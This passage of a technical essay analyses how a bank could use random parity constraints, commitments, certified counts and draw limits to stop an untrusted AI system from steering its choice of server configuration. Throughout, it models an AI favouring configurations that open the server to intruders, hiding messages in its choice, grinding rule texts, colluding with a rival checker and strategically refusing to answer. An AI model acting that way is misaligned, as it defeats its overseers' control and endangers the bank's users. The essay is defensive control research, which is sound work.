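Suppose the bank publishes one weighting, with weights from 1 to 10,000, and then asks the AI system to help write the rules. Any 18 settings have 2^18 = 262,144 on/off patterns but at most 180,001 possible totals, so at least two patterns have the same total weight. A computer can find such a pair almost instantly. The AI system could find one for each of five separate groups of 18 settings, then write rules that allow only the two tied patterns in each group and fix the other ten settings. That leaves 2^5 = 32 valid configurations, all with the same weight, and the AI system can choose any of them.

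Fixed parity constraints are even easier to get around. The AI system can solve the 21 equations and write rules that only their solutions satisfy, so every valid configuration satisfies the constraints too. A single fixed rule is therefore safe only if the answerer has no influence over the question.

A long public list of weightings is harder to defeat. If the bank draws 8,192 weightings at random once, with weights from 1 to 10,000, then almost certainly, for every satisfiable set of rules of up to 10,000 bits, at least half of the weightings isolate a configuration. This includes rules that someone writes after studying the list. Once the rules are final, the bank can pick a weighting with 13 coin tosses and have at least an even chance of isolating a configuration. The bank still can't check the AI system's claim that its submitted configuration is the lightest.

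## How can the checker know how many constraints to add, and that one answer is left?

Twenty-one parity constraints suit the bank because 2^20 configurations are valid, but the engineers can't count the valid configurations themselves. If they ask the AI system and it says there are 2^10, they will impose eleven constraints, and about 512 configurations will remain for the system to choose from. An answerer can quickly prove that a question has many valid answers, but it usually has no quick way to prove what the checker needs to know, which is that there are few or that only one is left. Such proofs exist, but they can run to terabytes. The checker can instead impose more constraints than seem necessary, which takes little computation but means that many draws will leave no valid answer.

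Understating N helps the system considerably. Each of the 1,024 configurations that open the server to intruders survives eleven constraints with probability 1/2,048, so at least one of them survives in 37.5 to 50 percent of draws. With twenty-one constraints, this happens in at most one draw in 2,048. Overstating N gives the system no extra choice. If it says that N is 2^30, the bank imposes 31 constraints, and only about one draw in 2,048 leaves any configuration. The checker must therefore guard mainly against a count that is too low.

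### Proving that there are many valid answers

UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025) credits Goldwasser and Sipser with a protocol that proves, using public random choices, that a set has at least a certain size. Aiello and Hastad, in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Languages Can Be Recognized in Two Rounds*, give a short version:

1. The checker draws b random parity constraints and sends them to the answerer.
2. The answerer replies with a string.
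3. The checker accepts if the string is valid and satisfies all b constraints.

The checker draws constraints as usual, but sets their number, b, low enough that many answers should survive. If there are N valid answers, the expected number of survivors is N/2^b, so the answerer can succeed with probability at most N/2^b. The variance is no larger than the mean, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that no answer survives is at most 2^b/N.

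Suppose the AI system claims that N is 2^20, and the bank draws 15 constraints. If the claim is true, about 32 configurations satisfy them all on average, and the system can produce one in at least 97 percent of draws. If N were only 2^10, it could produce one in at most 3 percent. To tell 2^20 from 2^19, the bank can ask for ten valid configurations joined into one string of 1,000 bits. The two possible counts are then 2^200 and 2^190, and 195 constraints distinguish them as reliably as before.

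Publishing the constraints does no harm here, because the rules determine the set of valid answers before the draw. But a proof that N is at least 2^20 only shows that 2^20 is not an overestimate of N.

### Why the same test can't show that there are few

The system's reports that it found no survivor don't show that N is small. If only 1,024 configurations were valid, it would find no survivor in nearly every draw of 15 constraints, but it could also report none after finding 32.

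Proving that the set of invalid strings is large doesn't help either, even though the protocol applies because the checker can test whether a string is invalid. There are 2^100 − 2^20 invalid strings if the system is honest and 2^100 − 2^30 if N is really 2^30, and these numbers differ by only about one part in 2^70. Widening the gap by joining strings together would take about 2^70 strings.

There is also a general obstacle to proving that a set is small, because a protocol that could always do this could also prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. If we add forty free bits to every valid answer of a formula, an unsatisfiable formula still has no valid answers, while any other has at least 2^40. Fortnow's *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* cites a theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level if a fixed number of rounds of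 questions and replies were always enough to prove unsatisfiability.

Fortnow nevertheless found a protocol for proving upper bounds on a set's size that works when the checker holds a random member of the set and the answerer doesn't know which. The checker picks b random subsets of the positions in its secret string and sends them to the answerer, along with the string's parity on each subset. The answerer must then name the string. If the set is small, probably no other member has the same parities, so an answerer with enough computing power can identify the string. If the set is large, many members match and the answerer has to guess among them.

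Aiello and Hastad show that the answerer succeeds with probability at least 1 − (N − 1)/2^b and at most (3 + √5)2^b/(N − 1). With b = 24 subsets, the AI system would name the bank's secret configuration at least 93 percent of the time if N were 2^20, and at most about 8 percent of the time if N were 2^30. Aiello and Hastad call it crucial that the answerer knows nothing about the secret except that it belongs to the set. An AI system that had supplied the configuration itself could name it for any N.

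In these papers, the checker makes its own secret. In Fortnow's example, two networks may be the same apart from the labels on their points. The checker picks one at random, shuffles its labels, and asks which one it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful answerer can always tell, but if they are the same, it can only guess. The bank has no comparable way to make a random valid configuration. If it did, it could run that configuration, since nobody else would have chosen it.

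### Proving that there is no other answer

If the engineers impose some number of constraints and the AI system returns a configuration w, they can test w quickly. The claim that no other valid configuration meets the constraints belongs to coNP, the class of statements that a single counterexample can refute.

To check that w is the only valid answer left, the engineers can add a clause requiring at least one of the 100 bits to differ from w. If the resulting formula is unsatisfiable, no other valid answer is left. Conversely, adding one artificial valid answer to any unsatisfiable formula gives a formula with exactly one valid answer. So if uniqueness always had a short proof, unsatisfiability would too, and NP would equal coNP, which most experts doubt. Prices prove uniqueness for matchings, but matching is a much easier problem.

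An example in Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, shows what a proof of unsatisfiability looks like. Five of its six clauses are:

- x1 OR x2 OR x3
- x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3
- x1 OR NOT x2
- NOT x1 OR x2
- NOT x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3

Only 111 satisfies all five clauses. The sixth clause, NOT x1 OR NOT x2 OR NOT x3, excludes only that answer. The proof derives "x1 OR x2" from the first two clauses, and "x1" from that and the third. It derives "NOT x1 OR NOT x2" from the fifth and sixth clauses, and "NOT x1" from that and the fourth. The contradiction shows that no answer other than 111 satisfies the first five clauses.

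Each step of the proof lists the earlier clauses it uses, so a simple program can check it. The difficulty is the number of steps. Szeider reports these sizes and times for proofs made by ordinary solvers and checked by programs that are themselves formally verified:

| Statement | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pigeons don't fit into nine holes, one to a hole | 63 MB | 0.16 seconds |
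| A theorem about two-colourings of the 231 links among 22 points | 276 MB | 0.76 seconds |
| A similar theorem for the 190 links among 20 points | 58.7 GB | 43 minutes |

The pigeon formula has only 90 variables in its usual form, fewer than the bank's question. For the last theorem, the solver took 294 minutes to find the proof, much longer than checking it took. Szeider's tool checked a much larger proof of 491 GB, as well as 174 TB of proofs for a theorem about hexagons among 30 points in the plane.

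The tool reads a proof as the solver writes it, so nobody has to store the proof. Szeider proves that a corrupted or malicious proof stream can make the check fail but can't make the tool accept a false statement. The engineers could therefore let the AI system write the proof. They would need a new proof for every draw, because each draw has different constraints.

### Checking a count by asking random questions

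The sum-check protocol verifies an exact count without a long proof. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains how it lets a checker with limited time confirm that some object does not exist. The checker first turns its test into a polynomial. NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes a + b − ab. The polynomial equals 1 at every valid answer and 0 at every other string of bits, so N is its sum over all 2^n strings.

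For the single rule "x1 OR x2", the polynomial is p(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2. Suppose the answerer claims that N = 3.

1. The answerer sends g(X) = X + 1, which it says is p(X, 0) + p(X, 1). The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for x1, say 5. Since g(5) = 6, the answerer now has to show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 6.
3. The answerer sends h(Y) = 5 − 4Y, which it says is p(5, Y). The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
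4. The checker picks a random number for x2, say 3. It computes p(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, which equals h(3), and accepts.

An answerer that claimed N = 2 would have to send some g with g(0) + g(1) = 2, so it couldn't send X + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Unless the checker picks that point, the answerer has to defend another false claim in the next round, and at the end the checker computes the true value itself. The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the checker is extremely unlikely to pick a point where the false and true polynomials agree. Long formulas also need extra steps to keep the degrees of the polynomials low.

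The checker's work grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but the answerer may need exponential time. Computing the first polynomial for the bank's question directly means summing over 2^99 strings. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) avoid such sums by using binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a flowchart that branches on one variable at a time. Their answerer takes about 2.8 times as long to compute and prove the result as to compute it alone.

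They tested the method on formulas about a domino-placing game. On the largest, the checker finished in about one second after exchanging 132 MB with the answerer. A conventional method produced proofs of about 7.5 GB, which its checker took roughly an hour and a half to check, though that checker was written in Python, a slow language. The interactive checker accepts a false result with probability below one in a billion. But decision diagrams work poorly with many variables, and on a broader set of 172 formulas, the program solved 96 within ten minutes.

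Modern satisfiability solvers don't use decision diagrams. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) therefore gives the first protocol of this kind for the Davis–Putnam procedure, an older method that derives new clauses much as in the proof about 111. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) reduces the checker's work to time proportional to the formula's length, even if the underlying proof is far longer. But this protocol assumes that the answerer behaves like an oracle, whose reply to one question doesn't depend on the others, and an untrusted AI system could adapt its replies. The protocol's test cases are also small compared with those in solver competitions.

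### Certified counts

An answerer can also supply a certificate for the exact count. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) describes a format in which the formula is rewritten as a circuit that makes counting easy. The inputs to each AND gate share no variables, so their counts multiply. The two inputs to each OR gate can never both be true, so their counts add, once each count has been doubled for every variable that appears only in the other input. The certificate also contains a proof that the circuit and the formula have the same valid answers, so the checker doesn't have to trust the program that produced it.

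Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, turn such certificates into theorems in Lean. They tried 180 formulas from a 2022 counting competition and succeeded with 96, or 104 with longer time limits. For the 96, the median time was 30 seconds to produce the certificate and 16 seconds to check it. The largest certificate was 33.9 GB. Nearly all the failures occurred while counting or producing the certificate rather than checking it.

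Harder counts take far more storage and time. To prove that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8 (grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column), Fichte and Szeider needed 7.9 TB of certificates and 90 hours of checking. They also found that an older, unverified checker reported the wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. Counts are more fragile than proofs of unsatisfiability because an additional clause or variable can change a count but can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable.

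Certified counts can also prove that an answer is unique. Fichte and Szeider combined 113 such counts to prove that, apart from relabelling, only one network of 13 points has neither a triangle nor five points with no links among them. Lean took 79 seconds to check the result.

For the bank, one certified count of the answers to the original question would be enough to choose k for every draw. But a checker that can verify exact counts doesn't need isolation. It can ask how many valid configurations begin with 0, set the first bit to 0 with probability equal to their share of all valid configurations, and continue in the same way with the other bits. After a hundred verified counts, it has a valid configuration drawn uniformly at random. If it has the circuit, it can draw one without asking anything, by choosing between the inputs of each OR gate in proportion to their counts.

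### Certified estimates

A rough count is enough to choose k. ApproxMC, a widely used program for estimating counts, adds random parity constraints until only a few answers remain, counts them, and doubles the result once for each constraint. For the bank, fourteen constraints would leave about 64 configurations. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose result a checker can verify. At its usual settings, this version takes the median of nine rounds, and the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80 percent.

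In each round, the certificate shows that the last constraint brought the number of survivors below a threshold of 73. It lists at least 73 answers that survive before that constraint is added, and all the answers that survive after. The checker can test every answer on both lists directly, but it also needs a proof of unsatisfiability to show that no survivors are missing from the second list. The random bits come from a source that the checker trusts, so the answerer can't choose convenient constraints.

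Tan and colleagues ran the program on 1,896 formulas with limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 GB of memory. It produced certificates for 1,202 of them, and the checker verified 1,018 of these within the same limits. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting. Most failures were due to running out of memory.

The proofs were manageable only because the format includes steps that add parity constraints together. The best of three other methods, which lacked such steps, verified 623 certificates, and on formulas that both methods could handle, its proofs were about thirty times larger on average. The same difficulty affects a proof that only one configuration survives twenty-one parity constraints.

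If an estimate is within a factor of 1.8, the largest and smallest possible values of N differ by a factor of 3.24. The bank can choose the smallest number of constraints k that would leave an average of at most 1/2 survivor if N had its largest possible value. The true average μ is then at least 1/13, and at least 7 percent of draws isolate a configuration.

### Paying someone else to look

A checker could avoid verifying long proofs by offering a second answerer a reward for finding another survivor. If the bank's AI system submits w and a rival system submits a different configuration that passes every test, the engineers know that the first system had a choice, so they pay the rival and draw again. If the rival finds nothing, they accept w and pay no reward.

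With twenty-one constraints, of the draws that leave at least one configuration, at most a third leave more than one. If the rival finds and reports another remaining configuration nine times out of ten when there is one, the first system had more than one to choose from in at most one in 21 of the cases the bank accepts.

But the engineers can't verify that the rival found nothing. If the two systems cooperate, both can know of a second surviving answer, and the rival can stay silent so that the first system's choice is accepted. The share of accepted answers with a hidden alternative may then again be as high as a third. A larger reward helps only if the rival values it more than what it gains from the outcome, and a configuration that opens a bank's server could be worth more than any reward the engineers would offer.

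Two copies of the same model might not need to communicate, because each could work out which survivor the other would prefer. The bank could test the rival with questions it has built to have two known survivors. A rival that finds them all has shown it can search, but it could still choose not to report what it finds when a configuration it favours is at stake.

### Adding extra constraints

The checker can make a second survivor unlikely without proving that there is none. Each extra constraint halves the expected number of survivors, μ, but it divides the expected number of surviving pairs by four. That number is at most μ²/2, so two or more answers survive with probability at most μ²/2. By inclusion and exclusion, at least one survives with probability at least μ − μ²/2. Therefore

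P(two or more survive, given that at least one does) ≤ (μ²/2)/(μ − μ²/2) = μ/(2 − μ)

At μ = 1/2 this is one third. At μ = 1/16 it is 1/31, or about 3 percent, and the chance of isolation is about 6 percent per draw. The table gives the bounds for the bank's 2^20 valid configurations.

| Constraints k | Expected survivors μ | Chance of isolation, at least | Chance of a second survivor if any survive, at most | Average draws until one leaves a survivor, at most |
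|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1/2 | 25% | 33% | 2.7 |
| 22 | 1/4 | 19% | 14% | 4.6 |
| 24 | 1/16 | 5.9% | 3.2% | 17 |
| 27 | 1/128 | 0.78% | 0.39% | 129 |
| 30 | 1/1,024 | 0.098% | 0.049% | 1,025 |

Once μ is small, halving the chance of a second survivor doubles the number of draws. To get that chance below one in a thousand, the bank would need 29 constraints and about 500 draws, and each draw requires the AI system to search again.

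For this, the engineers need an upper limit on N, but not its exact value. If they can only be sure that N is at most 2^24, they must choose k as if N were 2^24, and survivors will be sixteen times rarer than necessary. The only limit that is always available is the number of strings, 2^100, which is useless here because the bank would need about 2^80 draws. The engineers could start with many constraints and remove one at a time until the system reports a survivor, but a system that falsely reports finding none until only eleven constraints remain would still have 512 survivors.

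Extra constraints do less against a small favoured set than the table might suggest. If the system has F favoured configurations, at least one of them survives with probability at most F/2^k, or μF/N. Suppose the system submits something whenever a configuration survives. The share of submitted configurations that it favours is then at most

(F/N) × 2/(2 − μ)

For the 1,024 configurations that open the server, this is one in 768 with twenty-one constraints and one in 992 with twenty-four, compared with one in 1,024 for a uniformly random choice. The extra constraints help more with preventing hidden messages, because a system that can choose between two survivors can send one bit to a reader who knows both. These limits hold only if the system never withholds a survivor because of which configuration it is.

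## Should the random constraints be secret, committed or public?

The bank should draw its constraints after the rules are final and show them to the AI system before it starts to search. If 1,024 of the valid configurations open the server to intruders, the chance that any of them meets twenty-one constraints drawn this way is below 0.05 percent. This bound holds however well the system searches, and even if the draw fails to isolate a configuration. If the bank instead keeps the constraints secret until the system has submitted its answer, the system can still choose which valid configuration to submit, and almost every submission will fail.

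| When the AI system learns the constraints | Chance per draw that it can get a favoured configuration accepted | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rules are final | up to 100% | The system can help write rules that suit the constraints |
| After the rules are final, before the search | at most 0.05% | Staff can redraw until they like the result |
| The same, but the bank commits to the constraints beforehand | at most 0.05% | The commitment may be breakable, and staff know the constraints early |
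| After it has submitted a configuration | 0.00005% | Whatever passes is the system's own pick |

To rule out the first case, the bank has to settle the rules, the test program and the number of constraints before it tosses the first coin.

### Secrecy until the answer is in

Random parity constraints treat all strings alike. Each string of 100 bits passes twenty-one of them with probability 1/2^21, or about one in two million. A system that can't see the constraints therefore has no reason to submit anything but its favourite. The favourite fails in nearly every draw, as any other configuration would, and when something finally passes, it is still what the system chose to send. A bank that kept drawing until a submission passed would go through about two million of them on average, and it might as well have accepted the first. (Secrecy did help in Fortnow's protocol for proving that a set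 is small, but there the checker held a secret answer of its own.)

Christiano's 2010 proposal requires the AI to see the constraints, because otherwise it can't look for the one message that will pass the filter. One commenter called the plan security by obscurity, and Christiano replied that it would work even on an AI that knew exactly what he was doing. His reply was about incentives, but it also holds for the constraints, since the AI can know everything about the method except how the coins will fall. The filter also accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and reports after exactly ten minutes, so that the AI can't signal by when it replies.

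A filter could keep its constraints secret if it received a long list of valid configurations instead of one. All 2^20 of the bank's configurations fit into about 13 megabytes, and a filter with the complete list would isolate a single configuration in at least a quarter of draws. But the AI system writes the list and could include only the 1,024 configurations that open the server. A configuration would then survive in about one draw in 2,048, and it would always open the server.

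The filter could require a list of M different valid configurations and release one at random. If the system favours F configurations, the probability of releasing one of them is at most F/M, which is one in 512 for F = 2^10 and M = 2^19. This method needs no parity constraints, but it works only when the list can hold a good share of the valid answers. If a question has 2^60 valid answers and the system favours 2^50 of them, it can fill a list of a million with favourites. With 61 parity constraints revealed before the search, at most one in 2,048 draws of the constraints would let a favourite through, and the system would need to submit only one string.

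### The bound on favoured answers

Let B be the favoured set. Each member of B survives k constraints with probability 2^(−k), and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Therefore

P(some member of B survives) ≤ |B|/2^k

For 1,024 configurations and 21 constraints, this is 2^10/2^21 = 1/2,048, or 0.049 percent. Mathematicians call this a first-moment argument because it uses only the average number of survivors in B.

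The argument needs neither isolation nor pairwise independence. If three configurations survive, the system can choose any of them, but it can choose a harmful one only if one has survived. The engineers don't need to know which configurations are harmful or how many are valid, but the harmful ones must be rare. If the system favours half of the valid configurations, the bound is 25 percent, which hardly restricts the system because at least half of all draws leave no valid configuration.

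The bound also requires B to be fixed before the constraints are drawn, so it doesn't cover hidden messages. For example, suppose two configurations survive, and choosing the first in dictionary order means "no" while choosing the second means "yes". The configuration that means "yes" then depends on the constraints. Only the number of survivors limits such messages.

Of the 2,121 coin tosses, the twenty-one that decide between odd and even are enough for the bound, because they give every string a 1/2^21 chance of surviving whatever the subsets are. Publishing the subsets early would still be a mistake. A system that knew them could write rules that give all the harmless configurations the same twenty-one parities and each of the 1,024 harmful ones a different set. The harmless ones would then survive together in about one draw in two million, while a harmful one would survive in one draw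 in 2,048. The bound still holds for each draw, but if the bank kept drawing until something passed, it would end up with a harmful configuration 1,024 times out of 1,025.

### What a commitment adds

The discussion so far assumes an honest bank. Suppose instead that an employee knows one valid configuration, w, and wants the bank to run it. The employee can pick twenty-one random subsets and write down the parities that w has on them, with no need to redraw. Then w always passes, each other valid configuration passes with probability 1/2^21, and w is the only survivor at least half the time. No one could detect this from the record, because the survivor of an honest draw also matches its constraints.

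A commitment makes this much harder. *Perfect Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP Using Any One-Way Permutation* (Naor, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 1998) compares it to a locked box that a sender hands to a receiver, who can't see inside until the sender opens it. The sender can't change the contents in the meantime. The bank could run its 2,121 random bits through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint before work on the rules begins. When the rules are final, it publishes the bits, and anyone can check them by recomputing the fingerprint. The employee can't swap the constraints, and the AI system, which has seen only the fingerprint, can't write rules to suit them.

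But the employee who made the draw knows the constraints and could fit the rules to them. To prevent this, an auditor publishes another 2,121 random bits once the rules are final, and the bank opens its commitment only after that. The constraints are the bit-by-bit sum, modulo 2, of the two strings. They are random if either party is honest, because the bank had to commit before seeing the auditor's bits and the auditor had to publish without seeing the bank's. Staff who dislike the result could still claim to have lost the file, so the bank has to treat a missing file as an incident rather than a reason to draw again. They could also publish a hundred fingerprints and open the most convenient one, so the bank must publish only one per question.

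No commitment can both hide its content from the receiver and prevent the sender from changing it if both have unlimited computing power. If the published value fits every possible content equally well, other openings exist, and a powerful enough sender could find one. Naor and colleagues make the hiding unconditional and rely on a computational assumption for the binding. They test for cheating by copying the sender after it has committed and letting the two copies try to open the commitment to different contents.

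That division suits the bank because the AI system has exceptional abilities and must not see the constraints. The staff only need to be unable to find a second opening until the box is opened. As Naor and colleagues point out, it is easier to trust that nobody will break an assumption in the next ten minutes than that nobody ever will. But the staff might ask the AI system to find the second opening for them. A plain fingerprint does not hide the constraints unconditionally, so the bank would need a scheme designed to do that.

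### Grinding

Instead of drawing the constraints at random, the bank could compute them by hashing the final text of the rules and stretching the result to 2,121 bits. Anybody could repeat the calculation, and there would be no random draw for an employee to redo. The Fiat–Shamir transformation does something similar for interactive proofs, in which a checker sends random challenges. It replaces each challenge with a hash of the messages so far, so that the prover can write the whole proof alone.

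The weakness is grinding, in which whoever controls the input tries many inputs and keeps the one whose hash is most convenient. Suppose the AI system helps to draft the bank's rules, and in eleven places it can swap two neighbouring rules without changing what they require. That gives 2,048 versions of the text, all with the same valid configurations but each producing new constraints. Each version has about a 1/2,048 chance of leaving a harmful configuration, so there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one does. With twenty-one such places, there are about two million versions, which a computer can test in seconds, and the system has the same chance of finding a version that lets through one particular configuration.

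Attema, Fehr and Klooß, in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs*, analyse how much grinding helps a cheating prover. In a protocol with µ challenges, a prover who computes Q hashes can in general raise its chance of cheating by a factor of about Q^µ, because it can grind each challenge separately. A bank would have the same problem if it derived its constraints in three groups of seven and let the system add a comment to the file before each group. The system would need about 128 tries to get a given configuration past each group, or about 384 in total, compared with about two million if the bank derived all twenty-one constraints together.

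Attema and colleagues prove that the factor is only Q + 1 for a large and widely used class of protocols. In these protocols, anyone who sees enough accepted replies to different challenges can work out the secret that the prover claims to know. However, running a typical multi-round protocol of this class several times in parallel brings back a loss that grows like Q^µ.

Designers of proofs can tolerate a factor of Q. An honest prover passes every time, so the designers can make the chance of cheating as low as 2^(−128), and 2^60 hashes then raise it only to about 2^(−68). The bank can't do the same, because the sixty extra constraints needed to offset 2^60 tries at grinding would also remove practically every harmless configuration. Deriving the constraints from a text that the AI system can vary is therefore unsafe, however many constraints there are.

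Leaving something out of the hash is even worse. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for a verifiable reward model (a model that scores the outputs of other AI models), describes known attacks in which a prover chooses a public input after seeing the challenge. Its prototype therefore hashes the request, a commitment to the model's weights, the verifier's identity and other data before deriving any challenge. If the bank hashed its rules but kept the limit on running costs in a separate file, the AI system could wait until it saw the constraints and then recommend whichever limit suited it.

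Grinding fails when the constraints also depend on coins tossed after the system submits its rules. The system can still prepare 2,048 versions, but it has to submit one before it knows which would have helped.

### Constraints that arrive one at a time

Naor and colleagues build their commitment from parity constraints, using a technique called interactive hashing. The sender picks a random n-bit string x and computes y = f(x), where f is a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse and maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. The receiver names random subsets of positions one at a time, and the sender states the parity of y on each. Each reply halves the number of strings that fit, so exactly two are left after n − 1 replies. For example, if y = 101 and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the sender replies "odd" twice, and the strings that fit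 are 010 and 101.

The sender then sends the bit it wants to commit to, flipped if y is the second of the two strings in dictionary order. To open the commitment, it reveals the bit and x. Even a receiver with unlimited computing power can't tell beforehand which of the two strings is y, so it learns nothing about the bit.

To open the commitment both ways, a sender would have to reverse f on both strings. If it knew all the subsets in advance, it might be able to look for two inputs whose images give identical replies, and only then choose y. Naor and colleagues call such senders "late choosers". Sending the subsets one by one forces a late chooser to reply before it knows what comes next. Nothing forces the sender to settle on y at the start, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. It guarantees that if an efficient sender can open the commitment both ways with probability ε, then an efficient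 algorithm can reverse f on a random string with probability at least

ε^10/(65e³(4n)^8)

If f is one-way, no such algorithm exists, so a sender's chance of cheating must be negligible. This is a guarantee for long strings, but for n = 100 and ε = 1/2, the algorithm would succeed about once in 10^27 attempts, which isn't much better than guessing (about once in 10^30). Naor and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the formula.

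The AI system could commit itself to a configuration in the same way, by stating its configuration's parities on thirty random subsets. On average, about 512 pairs of the million valid configurations have the same parities on all thirty subsets. If the system saw all the subsets before replying, it could give the parities that one of these pairs shares and choose between the two configurations later. If it has to answer each subset before it sees the next, the chance that two valid configurations fit all its replies is at most about 1 percent, whatever its strategy. This is because a random subset splits a large group of configurations nearly in half, so only a few of the million still fit after about twenty replies, and each further subset has a 1/2 chance of separating any two that remain.

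Interactive hashing can keep a system from changing its answer later, but it doesn't restrict which answer the system chooses, because the system supplies the parities itself and its own string always fits. In isolation, the checker's coins set each parity to odd or even, and nearly every string fails. Sending these constraints one by one makes no difference, unless the system can break off in between.

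In 1993, Damgård used the technique to protect provers against a checker that chooses its bits when the protocol requires random ones. Damgård, Goldreich and Wigderson (1994) replaced the technique with ordinary hashing, which typically takes far fewer rounds. Their method needs no computational assumption.

### Where the random bits come from

The bound on favoured answers and the proof of isolation rely only on the probabilities of coin tosses, so they hold against an answerer of any ability. Fingerprints and most other commitments assume that certain calculations are too hard, and AI systems have begun to undermine some assumptions of this kind. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses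 lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

The statement names no algorithm, so a bank can't tell from it whether its own commitment scheme is sound. The bank is less exposed than someone who wants to keep a secret for decades, because the commitment only has to hold until the bank reveals the constraints. But the answerer may be a model like the ones that found these weaknesses, and it could use an attack that nobody has announced.

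If the rules are final and witnesses are in the room, the bank can avoid the problem by throwing dice to choose the constraints, without any cryptography. Picking a function from the hash family that maps w to aw + c takes only 200 random bits, which twenty dice, each read as odd or even, supply in ten throws.

Doubts about constants can last a long time when nobody has witnessed the draw, as happened with a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects on which many digital signatures rely. Each curve came with a seed, an arbitrary-looking string whose hash determined one of the curve's coefficients, to show that nobody had picked the coefficient. But *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) without any explanation. The agency could have tried one seed after another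 until the hash gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew, a practice called grinding. Cook says in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) that the suspicion was reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

The best available story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgot the exact words. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic found the real origin. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. The seeds are the output of drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time of day. The seed of the widely used curve P-256 is the 1,842nd that the generator produced after someone started it at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16,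 1997.

The discovery leaves little room for grinding. The mathematicians Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how someone with 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed could have aimed for a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could pick any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first sixteen suitable seeds after it, it would have barely 30 bits of freedom. About half of the seeds that meet the known criteria never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation for their absence.

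Thirty bits of freedom are too few to plant a weakness in a curve, but they are enough to rig the bank's draw. About 512 of the 2^30 possible draws would let any given configuration through all twenty-one constraints, so an employee who could choose the starting second and one of sixteen outputs could almost certainly get a favoured configuration through. The bank therefore needs more than a believable account of where the constants came from. It has to announce beforehand who will throw which dice, when, and how they will read them, so that no choice is left once the throwing starts.

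A generator seeded with the clock time would also be too predictable. If the AI system knows which day the bank will seed it, there are only 86,400 possible sets of constraints, one for each second. The system can construct a configuration that meets four of these sets at once, since that takes 84 equations in 100 unknown bits. If it can get 1,024 such configurations past the people who approve the rules, they cover 4,096 of the 86,400 seconds. One of them would then survive in nearly 5 percent of draws, about a hundred times as often as the bound allows for truly random constraints.

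## What can the answerer gain by refusing to answer?

If the bank draws new constraints every time the AI system reports finding nothing, the system can keep reporting nothing until the constraints allow one of the 1,024 configurations that open the server to intruders. With twenty-one constraints, this takes about 2,048 draws on average, and the system is certain to succeed eventually. If the bank stops after ten draws, the chance that a harmful configuration becomes available is at most 0.49 percent, and an honest system still finds an answer more than 99 percent of the time. The bank therefore has to set a limit on the number of draws before it starts.

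### Why a refusal looks like an empty draw

With twenty-one constraints, the expected number of valid configurations that survive is μ = 1/2, and between 50 and 62.5 percent of draws leave none, so finding nothing is the most common result. A system that had found a survivor but withheld it to stop the bank from running it would also report finding nothing. To prove that no survivor exists, the system would need a proof of unsatisfiability, which can take up terabytes.

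Over many draws, the engineers can compare how often the system answers with how often an honest system would. A system that answered only with one of the 1,024 harmful configurations would answer one draw in 2,048 instead of at least three in eight, so twenty draws in a row without an answer would be very suspicious. Less frequent refusals are harder to detect. Suppose one configuration in eight records the system's activity in detail, and the system refuses whenever only such a configuration survives. If an honest system would answer 45 percent of draws, this one answers about 40 percent. The engineers know only that the honest rate lies between 37.5 and 50 percent, so they can't tell this system from an honest one.

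### The bound for several draws

In a single draw, some member of the favoured set B survives with probability at most |B|/2^k. The chance that this happens in at least one of T draws is no more than the sum of the chances for each, so

P(some member of B survives in at least one of T draws) ≤ T|B|/2^k

The bound holds whatever the system wants and however it decides when to refuse. For the 1,024 harmful configurations and k = 21, it gives the figures in the second column. The third column uses the fact that each draw leaves a survivor with probability at least 3/8.

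| Draws allowed | Chance that a harmful configuration becomes available, at most | Chance that an honest system finds nothing, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0.49% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 4.9% | practically zero |

The bound is close to the truth here. For 100 draws the actual chance is about 4.8 percent.

If the system waits through T = c/μ draws, the bound becomes c|B|/N, because 2^k = N/μ. A uniformly random choice among the valid answers would pick a favoured one with probability |B|/N, so waiting multiplies that chance by at most c. For the bank, |B|/N is 1/1,024 and ten draws correspond to c = 5.

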